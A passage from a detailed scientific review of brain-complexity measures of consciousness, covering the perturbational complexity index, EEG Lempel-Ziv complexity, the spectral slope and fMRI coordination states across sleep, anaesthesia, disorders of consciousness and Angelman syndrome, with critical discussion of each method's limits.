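| N1 | 1 | 0.39 | – |
| REM sleep | 1 | 0.46 | – |

The lowest waking value was 0.44, and the highest value in NREM sleep or full anaesthesia was 0.31. This gap matters more than the difference between the averages, because many measures of brain activity differ on average between wakefulness and sleep but overlap too much to be of much use for judging a single person. In the waking volunteers, PCI did not depend significantly on which of five areas the experimenters stimulated, on the strength of the pulse, or on whether the eyes were open. The scores in sleep and under the three drugs were also similar, although the drugs do not all act on the same receptors, so PCI is unlikely to be detecting just a side effect of drugs acting on one receptor.

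Casali and colleagues also recalculated the index for increasingly long stretches of the response. At first, complexity grew at much the same rate in every state. At about 100 milliseconds it levelled off in sleep and anaesthesia but kept rising in wakefulness. The early, local part of the response therefore contributes little to the difference between states, which appears when activity has had time to travel to other regions and back.

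The REM value is the only one in the table that can help show whether PCI follows experience, arousal or responsiveness. The volunteer was asleep and did not respond, but reported a dream on waking, and the PCI of 0.46 was within the waking range. This result would be expected if PCI measures experience rather than wakefulness. However, it comes from one person, and Casali and colleagues called for more tests during dreaming and under ketamine.

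The intermediate values are harder to interpret. Six volunteers received enough propofol that they reacted only when someone called their name loudly or prodded them gently, and their scores fell between those for wakefulness and full anaesthesia. Casali and colleagues took this as evidence that PCI tracks graded changes in the level of consciousness. Yet the volunteer in N1 also scored 0.39, and people woken from N1 report an experience about as often as people woken from REM sleep. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the lower PCI in N1 means that the experience is poorer or reflects drowsiness.

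### Patients with brain injuries

Such an index is most useful to doctors when a patient has come out of a coma but cannot communicate. A patient in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, opens their eyes and has sleep-wake cycles but makes only reflex movements. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows some purposeful behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes or obeying a simple command, but cannot hold a basic exchange. A patient with locked-in syndrome is fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and may be able to communicate only by moving their eyes.

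Casali and colleagues tested 20 patients, most of whom they stimulated at several places.

- Six vegetative patients scored 0.19 to 0.31, the same range as healthy people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia.
- Six minimally conscious patients scored 0.32 to 0.49.
- Six who had recovered some communication, but still had severe disabilities, scored 0.37 to 0.52.
- Two with locked-in syndrome scored 0.51 to 0.62, as high as healthy people who are awake.

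The most useful comparison is between vegetative patients, who have their eyes open and can seem awake, and locked-in patients, who can barely move. PCI matched the presumed state of consciousness in both groups, so it does not simply measure whether someone looks awake or can move. But there were only two locked-in patients, and the lowest PCI among minimally conscious patients was just 0.01 above the highest among vegetative patients.

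Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for a cut-off in a larger group. They began with 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, some healthy and some with brain injuries but able to communicate. The conscious group included people who were awake and people who had been unresponsive while dreaming or on ketamine but described an experience afterwards. The unconscious group had been in deep NREM sleep or under midazolam, propofol or xenon, and had nothing to report. A PCI cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error.

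This perfect score is partly due to the method, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best for these 150 people and then tested it on the same people. A fairer test came from 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, of whom 36 (94.7%) scored above the cut-off. In Moscow, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, applied the published cut-off to their own patients and detected about 92% of those who were minimally conscious. The 0.31 cut-off therefore also works outside the hospitals where researchers first set it, although it misses a few patients who show signs of consciousness.

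A patient's PCI can disagree with their behavioural score. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes a patient whose PCI was 0.28 before a course of magnetic stimulation and 0.37 after it. The first value was in the vegetative range, which did not match the patient's score on a standard behavioural test. The researchers pointed out that the boundary they used came from only six vegetative and six minimally conscious patients.

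Nine of the 43 vegetative patients in the 2016 study had a PCI above the cut-off, within the range of people known to be conscious. Casarotto and colleagues suggested that these patients may retain a capacity for consciousness that they cannot express in behaviour. They were also more likely than the others to recover consciousness later. That makes the index useful for prognosis, but it does not show that the nine were conscious when they were tested. A brain might regain the ability to produce complex responses some weeks before it regains experience, and a patient who cannot communicate cannot report whether they are conscious.

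A low score does not show that the cortex has permanently lost its connections. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) links the loss of complexity in vegetative patients to off-periods like those of deep sleep. If the off-periods cause this loss, part of the damaged brain may be intact but unable to sustain a response.

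### When PCI and the ordinary EEG disagree

Most hospitals can record an EEG but few can do TMS-EEG, so PCI is worth measuring only if it provides information that the EEG does not. *Dissociations between spontaneous electroencephalographic features and the perturbational complexity index* (Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) compared PCI with spontaneous EEG in 39 minimally conscious patients and 39 healthy people. Slow delta waves usually accompany unconsciousness, while a clear alpha rhythm at the back of the head usually accompanies relaxed wakefulness. By these signs, about a quarter of the patients' recordings were mildly abnormal, over half were moderately abnormal, and 18% were severely abnormal, with delta waves dominating as they often do in vegetative patients.

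PCI was above 0.31 in all 39 patients, and it was no lower in those with severely abnormal recordings. The patient with the most delta activity and the least alpha still had a complex response to the pulses. Casarotto and colleagues think that slow waves from damaged areas can be large enough to dominate the signal at the scalp, although much of the remaining cortex works normally. Those waves are not synchronised with the pulses, so averaging removes them and leaves the response of the healthier tissue.

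The study gives good evidence that a slow, abnormal EEG does not rule out consciousness. It cannot show how often PCI would wrongly class an unconscious patient as conscious, because every patient in it showed some sign of awareness. Also, 28 of the 40 recruited patients had already taken part in the 2016 study, so the two results are not independent.

Casarotto and colleagues stimulated at least two places in the brain and kept each person's highest score. This is a sensible precaution in a damaged brain, where a pulse to the wrong spot may produce no response, but it also gives an unconscious patient more chances to score above the cut-off by luck. The patients had lower PCI scores than the healthy people on average, but their scores were unrelated to how well they did on the behavioural scale, and could not distinguish patients who understood commands from those who showed only simpler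 signs of awareness. Within this group, PCI was more useful for detecting consciousness than for measuring its degree.

In *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of specialists, Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) call behavioural assessment the gold standard for inferring consciousness in patients. They stress that any judgement about another person's consciousness is an inference. TMS-EEG needs specialised equipment and staff, and some patients cannot safely have it. Casarotto and colleagues recommend it as an addition to the ordinary EEG, mainly for patients in rehabilitation whose recordings are hard to interpret.

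### A faster version

The original PCI takes several minutes to compute for each session and requires many electrodes and a model of the head. In 2019, a team that included some of its inventors published a version called PCI-ST, for "state transitions", which works directly on the recorded signals.

To calculate PCI-ST, a program first combines the signals from all the electrodes into components. Electrodes whose signals rise and fall together end up in the same component, so a more varied response yields more components. For each component, the program compares the voltage at every pair of moments and marks whether the two values are close together or far apart. It then counts the changes between "close" and "far", called transitions, which show roughly how often the signal moves from one level to another. It does the same for the period before the pulse and subtracts that count, leaving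 the transitions the pulse added. It repeats this for different definitions of "close" and keeps the largest difference. PCI-ST is the sum of these differences over all the components.

PCI-ST therefore equals the number of components multiplied by the average number of transitions in each. In 108 healthy people, the waking responses had about 7.2 components with 6.7 transitions each, for an average score of 48. Responses in NREM sleep and anaesthesia had about 4.0 components with 3.5 transitions each, for an average score of 14. Both factors fell by nearly half, and their product separated the states better than either factor alone. This supports the idea behind PCI that variety across regions and variety over time both matter.

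The new version agreed well with the old one (correlation 0.82) and separated conscious from unconscious sessions equally well. It took 0.7 seconds per session instead of about 270. It worked almost as well with 19 electrodes, a standard number in hospitals, as with 60. Among brain-injured patients, it detected 45 of the 49 who were minimally conscious when it used 60 electrodes, and 44 when it used 19. It correctly classed all 16 patients who were clearly conscious. Its scores are on a different scale, so the cut-off of 0.31 does not apply to them.

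The drop in complexity is evidently a property of the responses and not of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, since other mathematical methods give similar results. *Fractal dimension analysis of states of consciousness and unconsciousness* (2019) describes an index based on how irregularly the response fills space and time. In 18 people, it separated wakefulness from NREM sleep, xenon and propofol almost perfectly when each person's states were compared with one another. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* reports that PCI closely tracked an index of awareness from a deep-learning program, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.89 in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

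### Pulses from inside the brain

Some patients with severe epilepsy have electrodes inside the brain for a week or more while doctors look for the source of their seizures. Researchers can send a brief electrical pulse through one electrode and record from the others. This method requires no magnetic coil, and the skull does not blur the signal.

The team that developed PCI-ST applied it to 84 such recordings, from nine patients awake and asleep. A 2023 study by Zelmann and colleagues added general anaesthesia. Mass General's summary of that study, *Cortical Network Engagement Differs During Different States of Un/consciousness in Humans*, reports that complexity and connectivity were lower in both NREM sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness. The pulses also caused fewer and smaller responses, which varied more from one pulse to the next.

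In sleep, however, the changes were similar across the brain, whereas under anaesthesia they were greatest in the prefrontal cortex. PCI would miss this difference because it reduces each session to one number. The difference could matter for theories that give the prefrontal cortex a special role, such as the global workspace theory. If complexity falls evenly in sleep, a disproportionate loss of complexity in the prefrontal cortex cannot be common to all unconscious states. Anaesthesia may disturb this region for reasons that don't apply to sleep.

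Like other intracranial work, these experiments are limited because the patients have epilepsy, many take drugs for it, and doctors place the electrodes where they expect to find seizures. But TMS-EEG has very different sources of error, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that complexity really does fall.

### What the pulse and the averaging can distort

A TMS coil clicks loudly and taps the scalp. The click causes a response in the auditory cortex, and if that response is richer in wakefulness than in sleep, it could raise the waking score even if the magnetic pulse had no distant effects. Experimenters therefore play a masking noise through earphones. The volunteers in Massimini and colleagues' study said they did not notice the pulses. Intracranial studies give stronger evidence that the click and tap do not explain the difference, because complexity still falls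 when the pulse comes from an implanted electrode, which makes no sound and does not touch the scalp.

A pulse near the side of the head also makes the scalp and jaw muscles twitch, and their electrical activity can swamp that of the brain. Ziemann and colleagues describe these artefacts as particularly difficult to remove. In the 2024 patient study, Casarotto and colleagues avoided many of them by stimulating about a centimetre from the midline, where there is little muscle, but this limits the choice of sites. The magnetic field also weakens so quickly with depth that a pulse mainly excites the surface of the brain. No one has measured PCI by stimulating deep structures directly with TMS.

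The choice of site made no clear difference in healthy people, but it does in patients. Severely damaged tissue may not respond at all, and a low score would then reflect the injury under the coil and give no information about the rest of the brain. If no patch is significantly active, the score can't be calculated, because every cell is 0 and the formula divides by the source entropy, which is then also 0. In the 2024 study, the experimenters used brain scans to avoid injured areas. They also watched the responses as they came in and adjusted the coil until the nearest electrode showed a wave of at least 10 microvolts in the first 50 milliseconds.

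PCI cannot follow rapid changes because it averages the responses to many pulses. Casarotto and colleagues recommend 120 to 150 pulses for each site, which takes four to five minutes at about one pulse every two seconds. A dream may change completely in that time, and a minimally conscious patient may drift in and out of awareness. The experimenters therefore stopped whenever a patient seemed drowsy and used touch or sound to rouse them before going on.

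Averaging also preserves only what is the same after every pulse. If the brain's response were complex but different each time, the average would look simple. This could matter in sleep and anaesthesia, where responses are more variable. In tests of PCI-ST, averaging over more pulses kept raising the waking scores up to about 150 pulses, but hardly changed the scores in sleep and anaesthesia. The extra data therefore did not reveal a weak but consistent complex response in the unconscious states, though averaging would still miss a complex response that changed with every pulse.

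### Calibrating on people presumed unconscious

The cut-off of 0.31 is only as reliable as the evidence that the people who scored below it had no experience. In the 2013 study, Casali and colleagues counted people under anaesthesia as unconscious if they did not respond to gentle prodding, and sleepers as unconscious if they had been in N3 for more than five minutes. Neither criterion shows that experience was absent, and many people woken from N3 report having had an experience. Six sleepers are too few to support a firm conclusion, but some of the low NREM scores may well have come from people who were dreaming.

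The 2016 benchmark improved on this by using what people reported afterwards. Relying on reports is reasonable for sleep, because the experimenter can ask people as they wake. It is weaker for midazolam and propofol, which can make people forget what they experienced. Strictly, Casarotto and colleagues found perfect agreement only between PCI and later reports. If experience and memory usually fail together under these drugs, the benchmark cannot separate them.

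*Connectivity differences between consciousness and unconsciousness in non-rapid eye movement sleep* (Lee, Baird and colleagues, 2019) used TMS-EEG to make the better comparison, between NREM sleep with and without experience.

Doubts about the benchmark weaken the evidence from low scores more than from high ones. Everyone in it who scored above the cut-off had confirmed being conscious, including people who had been unresponsive at the time. For scores below the cut-off, the evidence of unconsciousness is mostly that people had nothing to report. A PCI of 0.45 is therefore fairly strong grounds for treating an unresponsive patient as possibly conscious, but a PCI of 0.25 should not convince a doctor that a patient is unconscious. Casali and colleagues proposed checking the high scores further by measuring PCI in patients who seem vegetative but whose brain activity changes reliably in response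 to spoken instructions. Those changes are evidence of consciousness that requires no movement and is independent of PCI.

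## The diversity of the spontaneous electrical signal

Measuring PCI takes special equipment and several minutes of stimulation, so many researchers instead calculate the Lempel-Ziv complexity of an ordinary recording, which measures how varied the brain's activity is without stimulation. In *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) calculated this complexity from EEG as follows.

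1. Remove stretches spoiled by movement, filter out the hum of the electricity mains, and subtract from each electrode a weighted sum of its neighbours' signals, which reduces the blur caused by the skull.
2. Cut the recording into segments of ten seconds, with 250 samples a second.
3. Find the amplitude of each channel with the Hilbert transform, which produces a companion signal in which every wave lags by a quarter of a cycle. If x is the voltage and h the companion, the amplitude is √(x² + h²). It follows the height of the waves without rising and falling with each one.
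4. Write 1 whenever a channel's amplitude is above its own average and 0 whenever it is below.
5. Join the digits of all the channels into one string, one moment at a time. Two channels that read 0011 and 0101 become 00 01 10 11.
6. Count the words in the string with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, shuffle the digits at random, count again, and divide the first count by the second.

The shuffled string has the same length and number of ones as the original, so a score of 1 means that the signal is as varied as random digits. This avoids a problem with dividing by the theoretical limit, which can give short strings scores above 1.

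Other groups score each channel separately and average the results. A single-channel score measures only variety over time, while a multi-channel score also measures variety between recording sites. If 25 electrodes all picked up the same random noise, each channel alone would score 1, but the multi-channel score would be close to 0 because 24 of the channels would duplicate the other one.

Scores depend heavily on the method. Schartner and colleagues' volunteers scored within 25% of random digits even when unresponsive, whereas awake people in one of the single-channel sleep studies below averaged only 0.54. Scores are therefore comparable only within a study, and spontaneous complexity has no general cut-off like the 0.31 that researchers use for PCI.

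### Propofol and the stages of sleep

Schartner and colleagues applied their method to recordings of seven healthy volunteers before, during and after propofol. They used 25 electrodes spaced evenly over the scalp. They compared two states in one person using Cohen's d, the difference between the two states' averages divided by the spread of the individual segments, and counted a value above 0.8 as substantial.

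All seven people had lower signal complexity when they no longer responded to commands than when they were awake, and in six the difference was substantial. A single threshold separated the two states in everyone. Mild sedation, in which people still responded but slowly, was harder to detect because complexity was substantially lower than in wakefulness in four people but much the same in the other three.

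The same group studied sleep using electrodes inside the skulls of ten patients with epilepsy (Schartner, Pigorini et al., 2017, *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*). Complexity across widely spaced electrodes fell substantially in all ten during NREM sleep early in the night, recovered partly in NREM sleep late in the night, and was close to the waking level in REM sleep. The partial recovery might reflect a change in experience, since people woken from NREM sleep early in the night often have little to report. But slow waves also weaken as the night goes on, so the recovery may have nothing to do with experience.

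In *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*, Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023) give complexity scores for every stage. They recorded 27 people who had slept three hours less than usual the night before, and averaged the single-channel complexity of each half-minute of recording.

| State | Half-minutes recorded | Estimated mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 2,070 | 0.541 |
| N1 | 1,469 | 0.544 |
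| REM sleep | 46 | 0.532 |
| N2 | 2,130 | 0.496 |
| N3 | 356 | 0.451 |

The gap between wakefulness and N3 is 0.090, about three times the standard deviation between people. N1 did not differ reliably from wakefulness. One reason may be that people resting with their eyes closed have a strong alpha rhythm, whose regularity lowers the waking score. In *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States*, Höhn, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found that complexity was lower in people resting with their eyes closed than with them open, although closing the eyes does not make a person less conscious. They also suspect that the alpha rhythm is the cause.

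Rats show a similar pattern. *Lempel-Ziv complexity of cortical activity during sleep and waking in rats* (Abásolo, Simons and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from wires in the frontal cortex of 11 animals. Complexity was higher in waking and REM sleep than in NREM sleep.

The usual order, from most to least varied, is therefore wakefulness, REM, N2 and N3. The position of REM is the least certain. Höhn and colleagues recorded 28 young men on three nights each and found that complexity in REM sleep was well above that in N3 but significantly different from wakefulness. Aamodt and colleagues found no significant difference between REM sleep and wakefulness, but they had only 23 minutes of REM sleep. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* (Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that place REM just below wakefulness, level with N1, or between N1 and N2.

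Some of this disagreement comes from what researchers measure. When Höhn and colleagues kept only the frequencies from 30 to 45 cycles a second, complexity was slightly higher in every stage of sleep than in wakefulness. Results also depend on the part of the brain. Ibáñez-Molina and colleagues describe intracranial recordings in which a related measure, the fractal dimension, did not change between any of the stages in the transverse temporal gyrus, which processes sound.

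### Slow waves and the power spectrum

The large, slow waves of deep sleep could explain much of this without a loss of diversity across the brain. Abásolo and colleagues converted the voltage itself into digits, using 1 when it was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. They took 256 samples a second, so a one-second wave produces about 128 ones in a row and then 128 zeros, while a wave of 32 cycles a second changes digit every four samples. A signal dominated by slow waves therefore produces long runs of identical digits, which take few words to describe.

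If complexity falls only because slow waves grow, measuring it adds no information beyond the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the signal at each frequency. In the propofol study, the share of power in the delta band separated wakefulness from unresponsiveness as well as complexity did. In the rats, complexity during NREM sleep correlated strongly and negatively with slow-wave power.

#### Keeping the spectrum and scrambling the rest

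Researchers test this objection with phase-randomised surrogates, artificial signals with the same power spectrum as the real one. Any recording is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a strength and a phase, the point in its cycle where it starts. To make a surrogate, a program keeps the strengths, chooses new phases at random, and adds the waves up. In *Glutamatergic Neurons in the Preoptic Hypothalamus Promote Wakefulness* (2021), for example, Mondino, Hambrecht-Wiedbusch and colleagues made 50 surrogates for each mouse recording and divided the recording's complexity by the surrogates' average.

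If slow waves alone lower the signal's complexity in sleep, the surrogates of a sleep recording will score as low as the recording, and the ratio will be the same in sleep as in waking. If the ratio also falls in sleep, the spectrum cannot fully explain the lower complexity.

The ratio does fall under propofol. Schartner and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they divided by surrogates. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* reports the same fall in rats, over both the frontal and the parietal cortex. The rats' corrected complexity stayed below its original waking level even after they regained the reflex to turn upright, at least when the analysis included frequencies up to 175 cycles a second. So even the corrected score does not simply show whether an animal is awake.

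However, Schartner and colleagues gave each channel its own random phases, which also removes correlations between channels. Six of their seven volunteers had substantially stronger correlations between channels when unresponsive than when awake. Stronger correlations would also lower a multi-channel score, but not the surrogates' scores, so the drop that remained after the correction may partly reflect an increase in ordinary correlation.

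The rise in a person's delta power also did not correlate significantly with the fall in their complexity. This is weak evidence against a link, because in a group of seven, only correlations above about 0.75 reach significance.

Schartner and colleagues concluded that changes in spectral power could not fully account for their intracranial results in sleep. Abásolo and colleagues kept rats awake for an extra four hours, then compared the first two hours of recovery sleep with sleep at the end of the day, choosing four-second stretches with the same slow-wave power. Complexity was still 12.3% lower in the early recovery sleep, and 19.6% lower when they used only stretches with especially strong slow waves.

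Slow-wave power alone therefore doesn't determine complexity. But the rest of the spectrum can still differ when total power below 4 cycles a second is matched, and the early and late stretches were both NREM sleep. The difference in complexity may reflect how much the animals needed sleep. Abásolo and colleagues suggest it could reveal changes in the connections between neurons, and don't link it to experience.

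#### The spectral slope

A second test is whether the spectral slope, a simpler summary of the spectrum, works as well as complexity. EEG power falls as frequency rises, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the spectral slope is the slope of that line. It becomes steeper when slow activity grows or fast activity weakens. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, a study of nine rats, the slope between 20 and 40 cycles a second changed from −1.44 in waking to −3.12 under propofol. This means that doubling the frequency divided the power by about 2.7 in the waking animals and by about 8.7 in the anaesthetised ones.

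In sleep, the slope is a strong alternative to complexity. Aamodt and colleagues found that the two measures were correlated and varied similarly across sleep stages. Höhn and colleagues used a program to classify sleep stages from either the slope or the complexity at all the electrodes. The program did better with the slope, both for the full range of 1 to 45 Hz and the narrow range of 30 to 45 Hz.

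A measure that identifies sleep stages well may still be a poor guide to consciousness. The narrow-range slope was steepest in REM sleep, even steeper than in N3, so treating a steep slope as a sign of unconsciousness would imply that people are least conscious when their dreams are most vivid. The full-range slope avoids this error because it flattens again in REM sleep, when complexity also rises again.

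How much this overlap matters depends on the purpose. A doctor trying to detect deep sleep or anaesthesia could use the slope and ignore complexity. A researcher testing whether consciousness depends on differentiation needs evidence that diversity itself has fallen. But if off-periods are what reduces differentiation, diversity is lost through slow waves, and removing their effect from the score also removes part of what the theory is about. Surrogates can show that something other than the spectrum changes, but not which part of the change matters for experience.

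### Large slow waves in children who are awake

Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition that affects about one person in 12,000, allows a better test because it separates slow waves from unconsciousness. *Electroencephalographic (EEG) Biomarkers in Genetic Neurodevelopmental Disorders* traces the syndrome to the loss of the working maternal copy of the gene *UBE3A*, and lists delayed development, very limited speech, poor balance and frequent laughter among its features. Children with the syndrome have large delta waves across much of the brain while they are awake and acting deliberately.

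In *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity*, Frohlich, Bird and colleagues (2020) found that these children's delta waves occur together with complex activity. If complexity only reflected the amount of slow activity, it should be low in these children, even though they are plainly conscious. The result therefore counts against the simple form of the objection, and it agrees with the finding that minimally conscious patients with severe EEG slowing can still have a high PCI.

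Children with Angelman syndrome also give us a reason not to treat large slow waves as proof of unconsciousness. If the off-periods that silence neurons in deep sleep also occurred throughout their cortex, it would be hard to see how they could play or reach for a toy. The waves may therefore have a different cause, or the silences may be too local or too brief to stop the cortex from working.

This is a natural test, so no experimenter chose the differences it compares. *Delta rhythmicity is a reliable EEG biomarker in Angelman syndrome* describes a group in which 26 of 28 children had a history of seizures, and 24 of those 26 were taking at least one medication at their first recording. Epilepsy and medication both affect the EEG. Comparing a child awake with the same child asleep avoids some of this difficulty, since the diagnosis is the same in both states, but it reintroduces other differences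 between waking and sleep, such as arousal and movement.

### Measures that give noise a low score

Because the Lempel-Ziv score is highest for pure noise, several groups have looked for measures that are low for both rigid order and randomness.

Schartner and colleagues used synchrony coalition entropy, which measures how much the set of channels that are in step changes over time. In a simulation of eight groups of oscillators, it was low when the groups were almost never or almost always in step, and it peaked in between, where Lempel-Ziv complexity was lowest. Synchrony coalition entropy fell under propofol in all seven volunteers, substantially in five. But shuffled recordings still had the highest scores.

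Statistical complexity gives pure noise a score of zero. De Lucas, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing sleep stages through the complexity-weighted-entropy plane in human intracranial data*, applied it to recordings from 1,012 electrode contacts in 65 patients with epilepsy. They began by classifying short sequences of samples by the order of their heights. Three samples can come in six orders. The values 3, 5, 1, for instance, have the pattern "middle, highest, lowest". The next step is to count how often each pattern occurs, giving more weight to sequences with large swings, and calculate two quantities:

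- H, the entropy of the patterns, which is 1 if all are equally common and 0 if only one occurs.
- Q, the disequilibrium, which is 0 if all the patterns are equally common and 1 if only one occurs.

Statistical complexity is H × Q. Three simple signals, classified three samples at a time, show how it behaves.

| Signal | H | Q | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (all six patterns equally common) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
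| A steady rise (one pattern) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, … (three patterns equally common) | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The third signal repeats forever, so its Lempel-Ziv complexity would be close to zero in a long recording, but its statistical complexity is well above that of the other two. Statistical complexity is low for noise and for very simple order, but not for every repetitive signal.

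For the real recordings, De Lucas and colleagues used sequences of six samples spaced 40 milliseconds apart, which have 720 possible orderings. Entropy fell from wakefulness through REM and N2 to N3, as Lempel-Ziv complexity did, while statistical complexity rose. All 65 patients had lower entropy and higher statistical complexity in N3 than in wakefulness.

This result conflicts with the expectation that a better measure of complexity would be highest in wakefulness. De Lucas and colleagues interpret the rise as more structure in the patterns of the signal rather than more complex brain activity in general. The table supports this reading, because a slow, regular wave makes some patterns much more common than others. The recordings also lay close to the highest statistical complexity possible for their entropy, so the second measure added little to the first.

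The waking signal, by contrast, was close to random. The waking brain could still be organised, because one electrode records the sum of many processes, which may look like noise even if each process is orderly and they influence one another in specific ways. Detecting this kind of organisation requires comparing signals from different places.

The same recordings help to explain the disagreement about REM. Averaged over all contacts, REM differed only slightly from wakefulness, and only 39 of the 65 patients had both lower entropy and higher statistical complexity in REM. When the samples were less than 25 milliseconds apart, the order of the two states reversed. In the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, entropy was higher in REM than in wakefulness, and the change from wakefulness to N3 was about two thirds as large as in the parietal cortex. The time scale and the electrode positions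 can therefore affect whether a study finds higher or lower entropy in REM than in wakefulness.

### What a passive recording leaves out

A spontaneous recording is easier to make than a PCI measurement and can track much faster changes. Schartner and colleagues could distinguish wakefulness from unresponsiveness with 0.2-second segments in six of the seven volunteers on propofol, and with two-second segments in the seventh. Aamodt and colleagues point out that spontaneous diversity is more likely than PCI, an index of the capacity for consciousness, to reflect what someone is experiencing at the time.

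But a passive score provides little information about integration. In the propofol study, complexity calculated within a single lobe separated the two states about as well as complexity across the whole scalp. In the sleep study by Aamodt and colleagues, single-channel and multi-channel scores gave similar results. The drop therefore appears in each small area of cortex, and would appear even if those areas did not affect one another. These results fit the idea that consciousness requires differentiation, but they cannot show whether differentiated activity must belong to one connected system.

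Stimulating the brain helps show how far the effects of one event travel, which a passive recording cannot show because it has no known starting point. In the nine rats on propofol, an electrical pulse caused a similar first response during wakefulness and anaesthesia. The responses differed in complexity from about 80 milliseconds after the pulse, when the waking cortex was still producing new changes across several areas.

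*Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* describes an attempt in rats to estimate integration from the spontaneous signal with more elaborate formulas. Propofol and the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane reduced the diversity of the EEG, as expected, but some measures of integrated information increased. If those measures were accurate, integration would have increased as the animals became unresponsive, contrary to the theory that inspired the measures. More likely, the synchrony of slow waves raised the measures without reflecting influence between regions.

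## Changing patterns of coordination in brain scans

An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain at once, so it can show which distant regions' activity rises and falls together, and how this coordination changes over several minutes. In *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal coordination*, Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2019) concluded from such scans that consciousness depends on the brain's ability to sustain rich, changing activity. This is a version of the repertoire view, according to which a conscious brain keeps moving between many temporary patterns of coordination.

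Coordination alone cannot be the sign of consciousness, because researchers also find correlations between distant brain regions in anaesthetised animals and in patients in a vegetative state. One explanation is that spontaneous activity spreads along nerve fibres in any living brain, so strongly connected regions tend to be active together whether or not the brain is conscious. If so, we should look at how the correlations change from moment to moment and how much they differ from the pattern of fibre connections.

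### Anaesthetised monkeys and the wiring of the brain

Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues tested this in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity* (2015) by scanning three macaques awake and under two doses of propofol. They took the brain's wiring from a database of fibre-tracing experiments in macaques. The database grades the connections between 82 regions of the cortex from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The analysis had four steps.

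1. Take 84 seconds of a scan and calculate how strongly each pair of regions rises and falls together. With 82 regions, there are 3,321 pairs.
2. Move the 84-second window forward by one image (2.4 seconds) and repeat, which gives 464 sets of correlations for a 20-minute scan.
3. Sort the sets from all the scans, awake and anaesthetised, into seven groups with similar correlations. The typical member of each group is a "brain state".
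4. Rank the seven states by how closely their correlations match the wiring, from 1 (least) to 7 (most).

In the waking animals, how often a state occurred was unrelated to how closely it resembled the wiring. Under propofol, the states that most resembled the wiring were the most common. State 7 occurred 16% of the time in wakefulness, 41% at the moderate dose and 48% at the deep dose. States 1 and 2 never occurred under propofol.

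In wakefulness, activity in some regions fell as activity in others rose, even when the regions were far apart. Under propofol, these negative correlations almost disappeared, leaving weak positive ones. Barttfeld and colleagues connect this to global workspace theory, which holds that content entering the workspace suppresses competing content.

Barttfeld and colleagues think it unlikely that anaesthesia merely makes the brain visit the same states more slowly, because a slower brain should still visit most of them in 20 minutes. The results also hardly changed when they allowed for delays of up to 4.8 seconds between regions.

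Under propofol, the brain stayed in each state for longer, yet the signals from individual regions became harder to predict from their own past. The Hurst exponent, which measures this predictability, fell from 0.77 in wakefulness to 0.72 under deep propofol. It is 0.5 for a signal with no memory and higher when high readings tend to be followed by more high readings. Computer simulations suggest how both changes can happen together. When regions influence one another only weakly, the simulated brain has a single stable pattern, and its activity is like a ball rolling about at random in one valley. The ball never leaves the valley, but its exact position is hard to predict. When the influence is stronger, there are several valleys, and the ball moves from one to another.

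#### The same result with other drugs

Uhrig et al. (2018), in *Resting-state Dynamics as a Cortical Signature of Anesthesia in Monkeys*, reused the earlier propofol scans and added scans under ketamine and the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane, for a total of five macaques and three drugs. They sorted all the recordings together into seven new states.

| Condition | Time in the state closest to the wiring | Average rank (7 is closest to the wiring) |
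|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32% | 3.6 |
| Ketamine | 61% | 6.1 |
| Propofol, moderate | 67% | 6.2 |
| Propofol, deep | 58% | 6.2 |
| Sevoflurane, moderate | 31% | 5.1 |
| Sevoflurane, deep | 53% | 5.8 |

The state least like the wiring appeared only in wakefulness. Since the three drugs act on different receptors, the shift towards states that resemble the wiring is unlikely to be a side effect of one of them. But the ratio of negative to positive correlations did not change significantly under sevoflurane, so the loss of negative correlations was not common to all three drugs.

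The ketamine result could count against a link between this pattern and consciousness. If unresponsive macaques have vivid experiences on ketamine, as people often do, then coordination between brain regions can closely follow their anatomical connections during experience. The pattern would then be a sign of unresponsiveness rather than unconsciousness. However, these macaques received enough ketamine to stop them responding to any stimulus, including a toe pinch, and their EEG showed large delta waves. A dose that high may have ended experience too, but monkeys can't report whether it did.

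The samples are also small, and the groups contain different animals. Only one of the three monkeys scanned awake also received ketamine, and only one also received sevoflurane, so some of the difference between conditions may come from differences between individuals.

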